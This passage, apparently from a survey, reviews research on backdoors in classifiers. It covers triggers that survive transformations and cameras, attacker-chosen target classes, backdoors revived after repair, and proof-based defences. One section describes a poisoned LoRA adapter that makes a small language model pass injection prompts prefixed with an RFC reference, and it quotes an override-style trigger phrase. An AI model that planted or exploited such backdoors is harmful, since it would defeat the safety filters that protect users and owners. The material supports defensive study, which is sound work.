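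They tested both on a square patch, a faint blended square and the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, which also keeps correct labels. For the second half of the table, they also randomly flipped, shrank and padded the triggered images during training. All figures are success rates for a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Triggered images in training | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 4 pixels and pad |
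|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Untransformed | 100% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Blended | Untransformed | 100% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Label-consistent | Untransformed | 95.6% | 95.7% | 3.7% |
| Patch | Transformed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | Transformed | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Label-consistent | Transformed | 86.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |

Flipping didn't stop the label-consistent attack because its trigger is symmetrical. Shrinking and padding stopped all three attacks but lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6% on the model with the patch backdoor. Flipping lowered that model's clean accuracy by only 0.9 points.

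An attacker who knows about a fixed flip can also defeat it by stamping a mirror image of the trigger on the opposite side, because the flip will then restore the trigger's original orientation and position. Random padding is harder to anticipate because even an attacker who knows the method can't predict where it will place a particular image.

The attackers' reply in the second half of the table avoids this problem because the backdoor no longer depends on one position. It works only if the attacker guesses the likely transformations before planting the backdoor. In this experiment the guess was correct, because training and defence used the same two transformations. The attacker can't add this tolerance later by changing the trigger. It also lowered the label-consistent attack's success rate without any defence from 95.6% to 86.0%.

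The reply needs more control over planting than the original attacks, which an attacker can carry out by poisoning data. Li and colleagues applied a new random transformation to each poisoned image every time it was used in training. Someone who supplies only data could approximate this by including several transformed copies of each image. In the tests against defences, Li and colleagues also transformed the clean training images so that the model wouldn't learn to treat black borders as a trigger, and a data supplier would also have to arrange this. The attacker still activates the backdoor by adding the trigger and doesn't need the model's output.

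### Triggers in front of a camera

Photographing a trigger changes its position, size and brightness all at once. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) treat this as the main reason to care about mismatched triggers. They printed CIFAR-10 images bearing the square patch, photographed them from near and far, and gave the photographs to a standard backdoored model and one trained on transformed triggers. In the few photographs they show, the model trained on transformed triggers always predicted the attacker's class, while the standard model never did. They give no success rate.

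Chen and colleagues had run a larger test with real glasses in 2017. They photographed five people from five angles in each of two pairs, sunglasses and reading glasses. They tested the backdoor on one person at a time, after poisoning the training set with photographs of the other four and with digitally edited images. With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses triggered the backdoor from every angle for two of the five people. For the other three, they still failed from at least one angle with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were less reliable, though with 80 poisoned images they worked for everyone from at least one angle.

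Chen and colleagues found that they needed the real photographs as well as the edited ones, which fits the later results on transformed triggers. In both cases, the trigger still worked when its appearance changed, after the model had been trained on similar changes. A success rate averaged over angles may be of little use to someone standing in front of a camera without knowing what it outputs, because he can present only one angle at a time and may not know whether he needs to try another.

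### Choosing the class at test time

Each backdoor so far in this section has one target class, fixed when it is planted. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, let the attacker choose any class as the target when he activates the backdoor. Their simplest method divides the image into regions, one for each class, and trains the model to output a region's class when the trigger, a patch, appears there. The patch can be random noise, different every time.

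This method succeeded about 100% of the time for every class on three datasets. On one of them, CIFAR-10, the backdoored model had 92% accuracy on clean inputs, compared with 92.4% for a clean model. The attacker can plant the backdoor by poisoning data and needs only the map of regions to activate it. However, he must place the patch accurately, because a patch that lands partly in another region could trigger a different class. In the experiments with the square patch, a misplaced trigger usually had no effect.

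The more advanced method of Salem and colleagues does not need a separate region for each class. It uses a trigger generator, a small neural network that takes the attacker's target class and a list of random numbers and returns a patch. Changing the random numbers can produce many different patches for the same class. Because the patch itself indicates the class, the attacker can put it in any of the agreed positions.

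The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together. In each round:

1. The classifier practises on clean images with their correct labels.
2. The generator makes patches for each class, and the attacker pastes them onto images.
3. The attacker measures how far the classifier is from giving the requested classes, and adjusts both networks to reduce this error.

The generator learns to make different patches for different classes, because if two classes had similar patches, the classifier would confuse them and the error would stay high. This method also succeeded about 100% of the time. At test time the attacker runs only the generator, which doesn't need the image as input. To plant this form of the backdoor, the attacker must control training.

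The generator in *Marksman Backdoor*, the 2022 attack that lets the attacker pick any class, does look at the image. It computes

$$T(c,x)=x+g(c,x),$$

where $c$ is the class the attacker wants and $g(c,x)$ is a faint pattern made for that class and that image. No value in the pattern may exceed 0.05, which is about 13 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With 10% of the training samples poisoned, it succeeded between 99.7% and 100% of the time on four datasets, averaged over every possible wrong class.

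For comparison, the experimenters gave each class its own visible patch. At the same poisoning rate, these patches succeeded 48.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Poisoning half of the samples raised the patches' success rate to at least 95% but lowered clean accuracy by two to six percentage points. Salem and colleagues did much better with simple patches, probably because they used triggered images in every round of training, which exposed the model to them far more often.

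*Marksman Backdoor* assumes an attacker who controls training and can query the deployed model. Activating the backdoor doesn't use those queries, since the generator needs only the image and the chosen class. Planting it may not require control of training either. In one experiment, the attacker trained the generator with his own classifier as a surrogate, froze the generator, and used it to poison the data for a second classifier trained from scratch. The success rate on the second classifier was at least 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, even when its architecture differed from the first. The triggers transferred because the second classifier had learned from images made by the same generator.

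### Rewording a trigger for a language model

An attacker can vary a text trigger by changing its wording. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested which reworded triggers still activate a backdoor. A LoRA adapter is a small file of extra weights that specialises a language model for a task, and many people download adapters from public sites. The adapter in this study was for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, and specialised it to label prompts as benign or as injections, meaning text written to override an AI system's instructions.

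The attacker's trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" at the start of a prompt. RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle planted the backdoor by adding copies of injection prompts to 546 clean training examples. Each copy began with the trigger phrase and was labeled "benign". He then put 42 different phrases in front of 60 injection prompts and counted how often the model failed to flag them. Each column of the table describes one adapter.

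| Phrase before the prompt | 20 poisoned examples | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| The trigger with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| A different RFC number, section or verb | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| An RFC number with no section | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Another authority, such as ISO or NIST, with a section | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Another authority with no section | 3% | 16% | 18% |
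| A section number alone | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| An unrelated rare phrase | 1% | 3% | 3% |

An adapter trained on clean data scored 0% with every kind of phrase. The backdoored model learned to respond to "RFC" and a number, and largely ignored the section. Lelle had expected it to learn the trigger's general form, a technical authority followed by a section number. He calls the result token-level generalisation, tokens being the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The term is slightly loose, since lowercase "rfc" worked just as well and a model may read it as different tokens. References to other authorities also worked more often than unrelated phrases, so the model had learned a little of the general form.

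The backdoor tolerated changes to the RFC reference only as it became reliable. With 20 poisoned examples, a new RFC reference worked about half as often as the exact trigger, and with 50 it worked almost as often. An attacker with a weak backdoor would therefore do better with the trained wording, while one with a strong backdoor could use a different RFC each time, which would defeat a filter that looks for one exact phrase.

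An attacker can add the phrase without seeing the model's output. Lelle assumes that the attacker fully controls the adapter's data and training and can test the adapter on any input before publishing it. A user has to combine the adapter with the named base model, so the attacker's offline copy matches the deployed model unless the user trains it further or changes how it runs. The attacker can therefore use that copy to find out which wordings work. Lelle also assumes that the attacker can't insert text into a user's prompts, so whoever activates the backdoor must be able to submit their own prompt.

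The offline copy is valuable because which changes in wording still work depends on the model and the trigger. When Lelle planted the same trigger in Llama 3.2 1B, phrases beginning with lower-case "per" worked 90% of the time on average, compared with 5% for other phrases. He also tried a longer trigger made of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", on the original Qwen model. It succeeded 79% of the time with 25 poisoned examples, and still worked with a different verb or ending, but not with different capitals. Someone who had only poisoned a public dataset could not tell which of these patterns the victim's model had learned, and would do best to repeat the trigger exactly.

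## Experiments on models that their owners have tried to repair

When an owner repairs a backdoored model, the attacker's offline copy stops matching the deployed one. Suppose Snoogle taught the bank's classifier to approve any application containing a certain phrase, and the bank later fine-tunes the classifier on a few thousand applications it trusts. The phrase still works on Snoogle's copy but may no longer work at the bank. A signature backdoor should survive fine-tuning, but most experiments use triggers that the model learned from poisoned data, and further training can weaken its response to them. Observed labels don't solve this problem, because they don't show how the repaired model responds to the trigger.

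### What remains after repair

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, propose a measure of how much of a backdoor survives, which they call the backdoor existence coefficient. It compares a backdoored model $A$, the same model after repair $D$, and a clean model $C$. They first find the neurons in $A$ that react most to the trigger. They then feed triggered images to all three models and measure how similar the activity of those neurons is in each layer. If $S_{D,A}^{(l)}$ is the similarity between $D$ and $A$ in layer $l$, and the network has $N$ layers, the coefficient is

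$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}.$$

The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model scores 0. For example, if the similarity to the backdoored model in some layer is 0.8 for the repaired model and 0.3 for the clean model, that layer contributes $0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71.

Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed high even after repairs that had cut the attack success rate nearly to zero. This suggests that some of the backdoor remains, but a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights and may resemble it for other reasons. A separately trained clean model wouldn't share those resemblances, so the coefficient could overstate how much of the backdoor is left.

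Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested repaired CIFAR-10 classifiers more directly by briefly retraining them on 1,000 images, of which one to ten carried the trigger and the attacker's label. Five images with a patch raised the patch's success rate from below 5% to 100% for all five repair methods. A clean model given the same training stayed at 0.2%. The researchers kept the number of triggered images low partly because ten would have taught the backdoor to a clean model as well.

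Snoogle couldn't use this test as an attack because it can't retrain the bank's model. But the test shows that repaired models can differ from clean ones even when their attack success rate is low.

One repair held up. If Min and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored model on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, retraining brought the patch's success rate back to only 1.1%. An owner would have to know the trigger to do this. To find out why it worked, they mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of a repaired model, $W_1$:

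$$W_t=(1-t)W_0+tW_1.$$

When a model repaired by the usual methods was mixed with the backdoored model, the backdoor's success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. When the repair used the real trigger, the rate stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model made up over 80%. The researchers conclude that the usual repairs leave a model too close to the backdoored one.

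Min and colleagues propose a repair method called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which first reconstructs an approximate trigger from the model and adds it to correctly labelled images. At each training step, PAM calculates the correction for a model partway between the current one and the backdoored one, then applies it to the current weights. This pushes the repaired model further from the backdoored one. On CIFAR-10, the attack's average success rate was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after retraining, while clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, retraining brought the success rate back to 7.5%. The paper reports PAM's results only against retraining, so it is unclear whether PAM also stops an attacker who changes the trigger.

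### Changing the trigger to suit the repaired model

Zhu and colleagues keep the original trigger and add a faint second pattern, the same for every image, chosen so that the repaired model gives the attacker's class again. How the attacker finds this pattern depends on his access. If he has the repaired model's weights, he can calculate which changes help. If he can query the model, he can try random changes and keep those that improve the scores. If he can do neither, he can repair his own copy in several ways, find a pattern that works on all the results, and hope that it transfers to the owner's model.

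The main experiment covered seven backdoor attacks and six repair methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 network. The original triggers succeeded 98.3% of the time before repair. The table gives average success rates over the seven attacks.

| Repair method | Original trigger | Changed trigger, with the weights | Changed trigger, with queries | Changed trigger, by transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
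| NC | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% | 99.2% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% | 99.5% |
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% | 85.2% |
| FT-SAM | 4.3% | 96.0% | 75.1% | 84.8% (doubtful) |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% | 80.6% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% | 70.3% |

Snoogle's average gain over the original trigger was 76.9 percentage points with the weights and 43.0 points with queries. The gains would have been larger if every repair had worked. After NC, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and train the model to ignore it, four of the seven attacks had the same success rate as before, so NC probably hadn't altered those models and Snoogle wouldn't have needed to change anything.

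The query search allowed up to 10,000 queries per image and used the model's scores. A bank's letters would be a poor substitute, since each gives a single decision without a score. Even with all these queries, the changed trigger succeeded less often than the original in six of the 42 combinations of attack and repair. For one attack on models repaired with NAD, the success rate fell from 75.5% to 17.0%. An attacker who could see the outputs would notice this and go back to the original trigger.

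Min and colleagues also describe a "query-based" attack, but it requires the repaired model's weights as well as queries. They use the weights to retrain a copy of the repaired model and restore its backdoor. They then train a small network to produce a different faint pattern for each triggered image, to make the repaired model respond to the altered image as the retrained copy would respond to the unaltered one. The method also uses a model repaired with the real trigger, which an attacker with an offline copy could make.

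They report that success rose by an average of "66.13%" on CIFAR-10, across five repair methods and four attacks that had poisoned 5% of the training data. This must mean percentage points, because the repaired models in this setting had success rates between 0% and 5.8%, averaging about 2%. A relative increase of 66% would have left the average below 4%, while an increase of 66 points would bring it to about 68%.

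### Transfer, the only case without queries

Of these results, the last column of the table comes closest to Snoogle's position after the bank has repaired its classifier. Zhu and colleagues divided the repair methods into two groups of three, found a pattern using models repaired by one group, and tested it on models repaired by the other. The attacker therefore didn't need to guess the owner's method, and sent no queries to the target.

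The transfer figures for FT-SAM are almost certainly a copying error, because for all seven attacks they are identical, digit for digit, to the i-BAU figures for an attacker who has the weights. Without FT-SAM, changed triggers succeeded 86.9% of the time on average, compared with 19.5% for the original triggers on the same repaired models.

Transfer succeeded more than 76% of the time in 31 of the 35 remaining combinations and less than 25% of the time in the other four. For instance, the pattern for the Blended attack worked 93.4% of the time after repair with SAU and 24.1% after repair with FST. An attacker who can't query the owner's model can't tell which group it falls into. He can reduce the risk by testing the pattern on models he has repaired in other ways, but the results may mislead him if the owner used a method he hasn't tried.

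Transfer did better than the query search for every repair method, though the comparison isn't quite fair. In the transfer test, the attacker had five times as many triggered images and a different limit on the size of the change. He also had the weights of his surrogates, so he could calculate improvements, whereas in the query search he had to guess.

The surrogates and targets were apparently repaired versions of the same backdoored models. This setup matches an attack by a contractor who kept a copy of the model at delivery. An attacker who had only poisoned a public dataset would first have to train their own backdoored model, and the experiment doesn't measure how much this would lower the attack's success rate.

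Zhu and colleagues ran a second transfer test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs so that triggered images would match "banana". They assumed the attacker didn't know what task the owner would use the model for and so prepared the new pattern on captioned images. They then tested the pattern on ImageNet classification. After ordinary fine-tuning, the original triggers succeeded 56.8% of the time and the transferred ones 91.7%. After CleanCLIP, a repair method designed for such models, the figures were 26.8% and 70.2%. In each case, the attacker's surrogate was a model repaired by the other method. Zhu and colleagues suggest that transfer worked well because the two methods are similar.

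Min and colleagues got a much lower average success rate, 32.1%, when they prepared their patterns for one repair method and tried them on models repaired by others. They used a single repaired model at a time, while Zhu and colleagues combined three. Min and colleagues also penalised patterns that would fool a model without a backdoor. If much of Zhu and colleagues' success came from such patterns, the penalty would explain part of the gap.

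### Triggers that nobody planted

An attacker who has the repaired model may not need the original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues that a backdoor is a direction in the network's internal features, and that many alterations can push an image in that direction. The paper estimates the direction by subtracting the average features of images without the trigger from the average features of the same images with it. In one CIFAR-10 model, moving images' features 60% of the way along this direction raised the average probability of the attacker's class from about 7% to about 90%.

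The paper then searches for faint changes, which it calls alternative triggers, that move the features in this direction and also produce the attacker's class. The next table gives the results after two repair methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A useless trigger would score about 10%.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative trigger after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative trigger after NAD |
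|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The search needs the repaired model's internal features and finds a separate alteration for each image. The paper leaves transfer to other models for future work, so these results don't show what an attacker could do without access to the repaired model.

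Outsiders who never knew the trigger can also exploit a backdoor. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) worked with a poisoned classifier and some test images, without the trigger or the training data. They made the classifier less sensitive to noise, generated adversarial examples for it, and searched these for odd patches of colour. They then cut out a patch, or made a new one in the same colour, and used it as a trigger on other images.

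The experiments used classifiers of two or five ImageNet classes, poisoned in three ways. The outsider's patch beat the original trigger in all six cases. With two classes and a BadNets backdoor, it succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the original. The outsider could build several patches and keep the best, an advantage over the poisoner, who had fixed the trigger in advance.

These classifiers hadn't been repaired, and the method works only for patch triggers. Still, an outsider who has made a patch from a copy of the model can apply that patch to new images without querying the deployed model.

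### Backdoors or ordinary adversarial examples

A changed trigger might work as an ordinary adversarial example, without using the old backdoor. In that case the repair may have removed the backdoor completely, and the owner would gain little by replacing the model with a clean one.

Snoogle would care only whether the application got approved, but how much planting the backdoor helped depends on which explanation is right. Running the same search on clean models, as Zhu and colleagues did, can test this.

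| Network and dataset | Clean model, with the weights | Repaired model, with the weights | Clean model, with queries | Repaired model, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |

Repaired models were always easier to fool than models that had never been backdoored, so the former backdoor probably helped. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the setting of the main experiment, the backdoor added only nine points when the attack used the model's weights and three when it used queries. Most of the main reported gain there could have come from ordinary adversarial examples. The backdoor mattered much more on Tiny ImageNet, where it added 31 and 27 points respectively.

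Zhu and colleagues do not report transfer results for clean models. This is a serious gap in their evidence on attacks without query access, because transfer is their only test of such attacks. A pattern that fools three repaired models might also fool a clean model trained on the same data, in which case an attacker could have achieved much the same result without planting a backdoor.

Min and colleagues had the same problem and added the penalty because the first version of their attack fooled clean models too. With the penalty, the altered images had little success on clean models but still worked on repaired ones. The patterns also did little on repaired models when the image didn't contain the original trigger. An ordinary adversarial pattern shouldn't need the trigger, so this is good evidence that the attack revived the old backdoor. However, the attacker in these tests had the repaired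 model's weights. The transfer rate of 32.1% is a better guide for an attacker who doesn't have them.

Sun and colleagues' controls also support the backdoor explanation. They asked volunteers with basic knowledge of machine learning to apply the method to a mix of clean and poisoned classifiers. The five who used the full method made patches that succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. If the patches had been ordinary adversarial examples, the two rates should have been much closer.

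It is still unclear whether the alternative triggers of 2026 work because of the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tests the original triggers on clean models, where they do nothing, but doesn't report how often its own search succeeds on clean models. It also shows that its alterations move the features along the backdoor direction. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because this direction raises the score of the attacker's class, and any successful adversarial example must also raise that score. The paper finds that a standard adversarial search, with no information about the backdoor, reaches similar success rates and a similar alignment with the backdoor direction.

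The results of *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* are also hard to reconcile with those of Min and colleagues. Both papers repair models by fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. Min and colleagues found that the backdoor then hardly came back, while *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* found that alternative triggers often still worked. The backdoor may have been gone, and the alternative triggers may have been ordinary adversarial examples. Or retraining on a few images with the original trigger may not reveal what the alternative triggers use. Running the 2026 search on clean models would help decide between these explanations.

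### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies documents an attack on a system in use. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves or took classifiers from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and poisoned models made for testing defences. In the studies of repaired models, they also did the repairs.

An owner might not recognise such an attack. Suppose the bank found that it had approved an application it should have refused, and that the application contained an odd phrase. The bank would want to try the same application on a clean version of its classifier to tell a revived backdoor from an ordinary mistake or an adversarial example, but it wouldn't have a clean version if it had bought its only model from Snoogle.

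## Defences that come with proofs

If a backdoor is undetectable, the owner can't rely on inspecting the model to find it. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume it may contain a backdoor. Undetectable backdoors also prevent the owner from certifying robustness. Suppose the owner tells the trainer to use a training method that produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If the trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor under that method, every input has a version that triggers the backdoor, yet no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a robust one.

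The owner can still change how he uses the model, or how the contractor trains it, without knowing whether a backdoor exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to hand-washing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

### Averaging over noisy copies

With smoothing, the owner adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. If $h$ is a model whose scores lie between $-1$ and $+1$, the smoothed model is

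$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb{E}_t[h(x+t)],$$

where $t$ is a list of independent normal random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a trigger moves an input only a short distance compared with $\sigma$, the noisy copies of the original and triggered inputs mostly overlap, so their averages are close.

In a one-dimensional example, a model returns $+1$ inside one interval and $-1$ everywhere else. Snoogle's trigger moves an input to the middle of that interval. The table shows the smoothed score there when $\sigma=1$.

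| Width of the interval | Shortest move from outside to the middle | Noisy copies that stay inside | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.0% | −0.84 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 38.3% | −0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 68.3% | +0.37 |
| 6 | 3 | 99.7% | +0.99 |

Smoothing averages away the narrow spike and barely changes the wide one. But to use the wide spike, Snoogle needs a trigger at least three times as large as the noise.

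Goldwasser and colleagues prove two inequalities about smoothing in their 2022 paper. Let $f^*(x)$ be the average true label of inputs like $x$. They assume that $f^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that the inputs are spread evenly over a region of finite volume. For inputs with $d$ coordinates,

$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\| \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{err}(\bar h)\le\mathrm{err}(h)+2L\sigma\sqrt d,$$

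where $\mathrm{err}$ is the average distance from $f^*$.

The first inequality limits what a trigger can do, and it needs no assumptions about the truth, the data or the model's behaviour. This matters because Snoogle supplied the model. An earlier analysis by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter assumed that the classifier was right for most points near the input, but a malicious trainer can make that assumption false. The second inequality limits the loss of accuracy and needs those assumptions, but the bank can also measure that loss on labelled data.

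The published proof of the first inequality drops a term when it expands a squared distance. The inequality is still true, and a direct calculation for Gaussian noise gives a constant of about 0.8 instead of $e\sqrt2\approx3.8$.

Smoothing takes many evaluations, though the number doesn't grow with the size of the input. By the bound in the 2022 paper, the bank must evaluate about 1,060 noisy copies to estimate a smoothed score to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, and about 106,000 to get within 0.01.

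The guarantee covers only scores, so if the bank approves every application with a score above zero, a tiny change can still reverse a decision when the smoothed score is near zero. This can happen in a network that uses random Fourier features. Averaging its raw scores shrinks every cosine towards zero, but adding the key still reverses each cosine's sign.

The guarantee is also weak for inputs of ordinary size. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, $L=d^{-3/4}$, the model's error is $\varepsilon$, and the noise is $\sigma=\varepsilon d^{1/4}$. The smoothed model's error is then at most $3\varepsilon$, and an attacker has to change on the order of $\sqrt d$ binary entries to move the score by more than a quarter. But with $\varepsilon=0.05$, the stated bound rules out such a move from a single changed entry only once $d$ reaches about 9 billion. The sharper constant lowers this to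 about 17 million, which is still over a hundred times the number of values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

An attacker who knows $\sigma$ before planting the backdoor can design it for larger triggers. The bank could add more noise, but too much would make the model useless on ordinary applications. Goldwasser and colleagues hope that owners can notice very large alterations by other means.

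Some backdoors work without any change to the input. The 2024 paper describes a hypothetical contractor, Eve, who builds a fraud detector for the United States tax authority and makes it pass every return from a secret list of favoured people. Eve can make the model give false answers for all inputs close to those returns without noticeably affecting its overall accuracy. The model then gives the same false answer for the noisy copies of a return as for the original.

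Smoothing doesn't rely on the attacker being unable to query the model. The first inequality holds for every pair of inputs, so even an attacker who has the weights can't find a small trigger that changes the smoothed score by much. Queries help with large triggers, because an attacker who sees the outputs can enlarge the trigger until it works. Without queries, he has to guess how much noise the owner adds.

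### Asking about random inputs

Smoothing evaluates the model at points near the suspicious input, where an attacker is most likely to have tampered with the model. Random self-reduction instead evaluates the model at several random inputs and calculates the answer for the original input from the outputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds and subtracts modulo $n$. Modulo 10, for instance, it keeps only the last digit. To find $7+8$, the owner picks a random number, say 4, and asks three questions:

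1. What is $7+4$? The program answers 1.
2. What is $8-4$? It answers 4.
3. What is $1+4$? It answers 5, the last digit of 15.

The random number cancels out. If someone had planted a false answer to $7+8$, the owner would usually avoid it, because he asks that question only when the random number is 0 or 8. If the program gets a random 15% of questions wrong, all three answers are right about $0.85^3$, or 61%, of the time. The owner can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common result. With 101 repetitions and a large $n$, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time.

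This works because the errors are scattered. A malicious programmer could instead falsify every sum whose first number is 7. That would spoil only 0.1% of additions modulo 1,000, but the answer to the first question would always be wrong. To defeat an attacker who chooses where the errors go, each question taken alone must be a random draw from all possible inputs.

The 2024 paper extends the idea to tasks whose true labels follow certain simple patterns. The attacker may supply any model that is accurate enough on average and choose the input $x^*$ whose label the owner wants. The defence is secure if its answers are essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The owner can check average accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, so security depends only on assumptions about the true labels and the distribution of inputs, which the attacker must not control.

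For labels close to a linear function, the owner does the following:

1. He picks a random point $x$ from the region that the inputs come from.
2. He draws a line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the edge of the region, and picks a second point $x'$ on it.
3. He asks the model for the scores at $x$ and $x'$, and extends the straight line through those scores back to $x^*$.
4. He repeats this many times and takes the median.

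Suppose the two points are 0.9 and 0.8 away from $x^*$ and score 0.48 and 0.46. The score falls by 0.02 over a distance of 0.1, so at $x^*$ it should be $0.46-8\times0.02=0.30$.

In step 2, the owner picks $x'$ with a probability proportional to $r^{n-1}$ at distance $r$ from $x^*$. This favours distant points and makes $x'$ as random as $x$. If $x^*$ is at the centre of an $n$-dimensional ball, only a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the volume lies within half the radius. With 100 dimensions, an attacker could falsify that whole inner region with almost no loss of accuracy, and an $x'$ picked evenly along the line would land there half the time.

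However, both points tend to lie far from $x^*$ and close to each other, which magnifies errors. In the example, changing the model's output from 0.48 to 0.49 would have changed the estimate from 0.30 to 0.22, turning an error of 0.01 into one of 0.08.

The next table gives the guarantees. The number $s$ is a security parameter, and the chance of failure becomes negligible as it grows.

| True labels are close to | Evaluations of the model | New labelled examples | Remaining error |
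|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of $n$ numbers | At most $640s$ per input | None | Up to $20n$ times the error the model makes on most inputs |
| A polynomial of degree $k$ in $n$ numbers | Proportional to $ks$ per input | None | That error times a factor of order $(nk^2)^k$ |
| A sum of a few heavy patterns in $n$ yes-or-no answers | Polynomial in $n$, $s$ and $1/\tau$, once for the whole model | Of order $\frac{s+\log(1/\tau)}{\tau^2(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}$ | A squared error of $\varepsilon_1$, slightly above the limit $\varepsilon_0$ on the original model's |

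In the linear case, the number of evaluations doesn't grow with $n$, but the original model has to be more accurate as $n$ grows. If an application has five fields and the bank wants final scores within 0.1, the original model has to be within 0.001 of the true label on at least 99% of applications. Snoogle can still choose where the final score falls within that margin of 0.1. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version removes this systematic bias by comparing the model with some labelled examples. The error then grows in proportion to $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$.

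The third row works differently. Write each answer as $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, and suppose the bank should approve anyone who owns a house ($x_1$) or has a guarantor ($x_2$). This rule is

$$\tfrac12(1+x_1+x_2-x_1x_2).$$

Any rule on yes-or-no answers is a weighted sum of such products. A rule is $\tau$-heavy if every product in it has a weight of at least $\tau$ in absolute value, and here $\tau$ is 0.5. The owner uses the Goldreich-Levin algorithm to find the heavy products in the suspect model, then discards the model and re-estimates their weights from labelled examples. Snoogle can't hide one of the four products or add a heavy one without making the model less accurate than the theorem allows. Discarding the old model also removes any trigger that Snoogle hid in the other answers.

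For yes-or-no labels, the theorem allows the model an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$, or about 1 in 576 in this example. A decision tree that asks up to four of 16 questions may have a $\tau$ as small as 0.125, which lowers the limit to 1 in 9,216, or about seven of the 65,536 possible sets of answers.

All three guarantees require the inputs to be spread evenly over their region, and real loan applications are not distributed that way. The method also cannot work for every kind of data. If the true labels follow no pattern, the answer for one input does not help predict the answer for another, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that the owner might as well retrain from scratch. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models, but they do not test it on any.

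These proofs also hold when the attacker can query the model. They cover every input he might choose, even if he knows the method, as long as the owner draws new random points after receiving the input.

### Verified training

A client could try to keep a backdoor out of the model by using verifiable delegation. The trainer proves that it ran a specified program on specified data, and the client checks the proof with much less work than the training took. The trainer then couldn't add a signature checker or edit the weights after training without failing this check.

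It could still plant the random Fourier feature backdoor, which changes only the random numbers used in training. Looking at those numbers wouldn't help the bank, since no efficient test can tell them from honest ones. The client has to control how they arise, and Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this:

- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that he sampled them correctly.
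- Several servers generate them together with a coin-flipping protocol, which works if at least one server is honest.

In a simple protocol of the third kind, each server commits to a secret string of bits before seeing the others' strings. The servers then reveal the strings and add them bit by bit, and the sum is random if at least one of the strings was.

Controlled randomness should also stop the collision backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which works by tampering with a random first layer. If the bank supplied that layer, Snoogle would have to find a vector that fits it, and the construction's security depends on that being hard.

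Producing the proofs takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. More seriously, the bank must be able to specify the training. If it hired Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle chooses the method and perhaps the data, and a proof that Snoogle followed its own instructions gives the bank little assurance. A proof of correct training also doesn't protect against poisoned data, since an honest trainer using that data would train the backdoor into the model.

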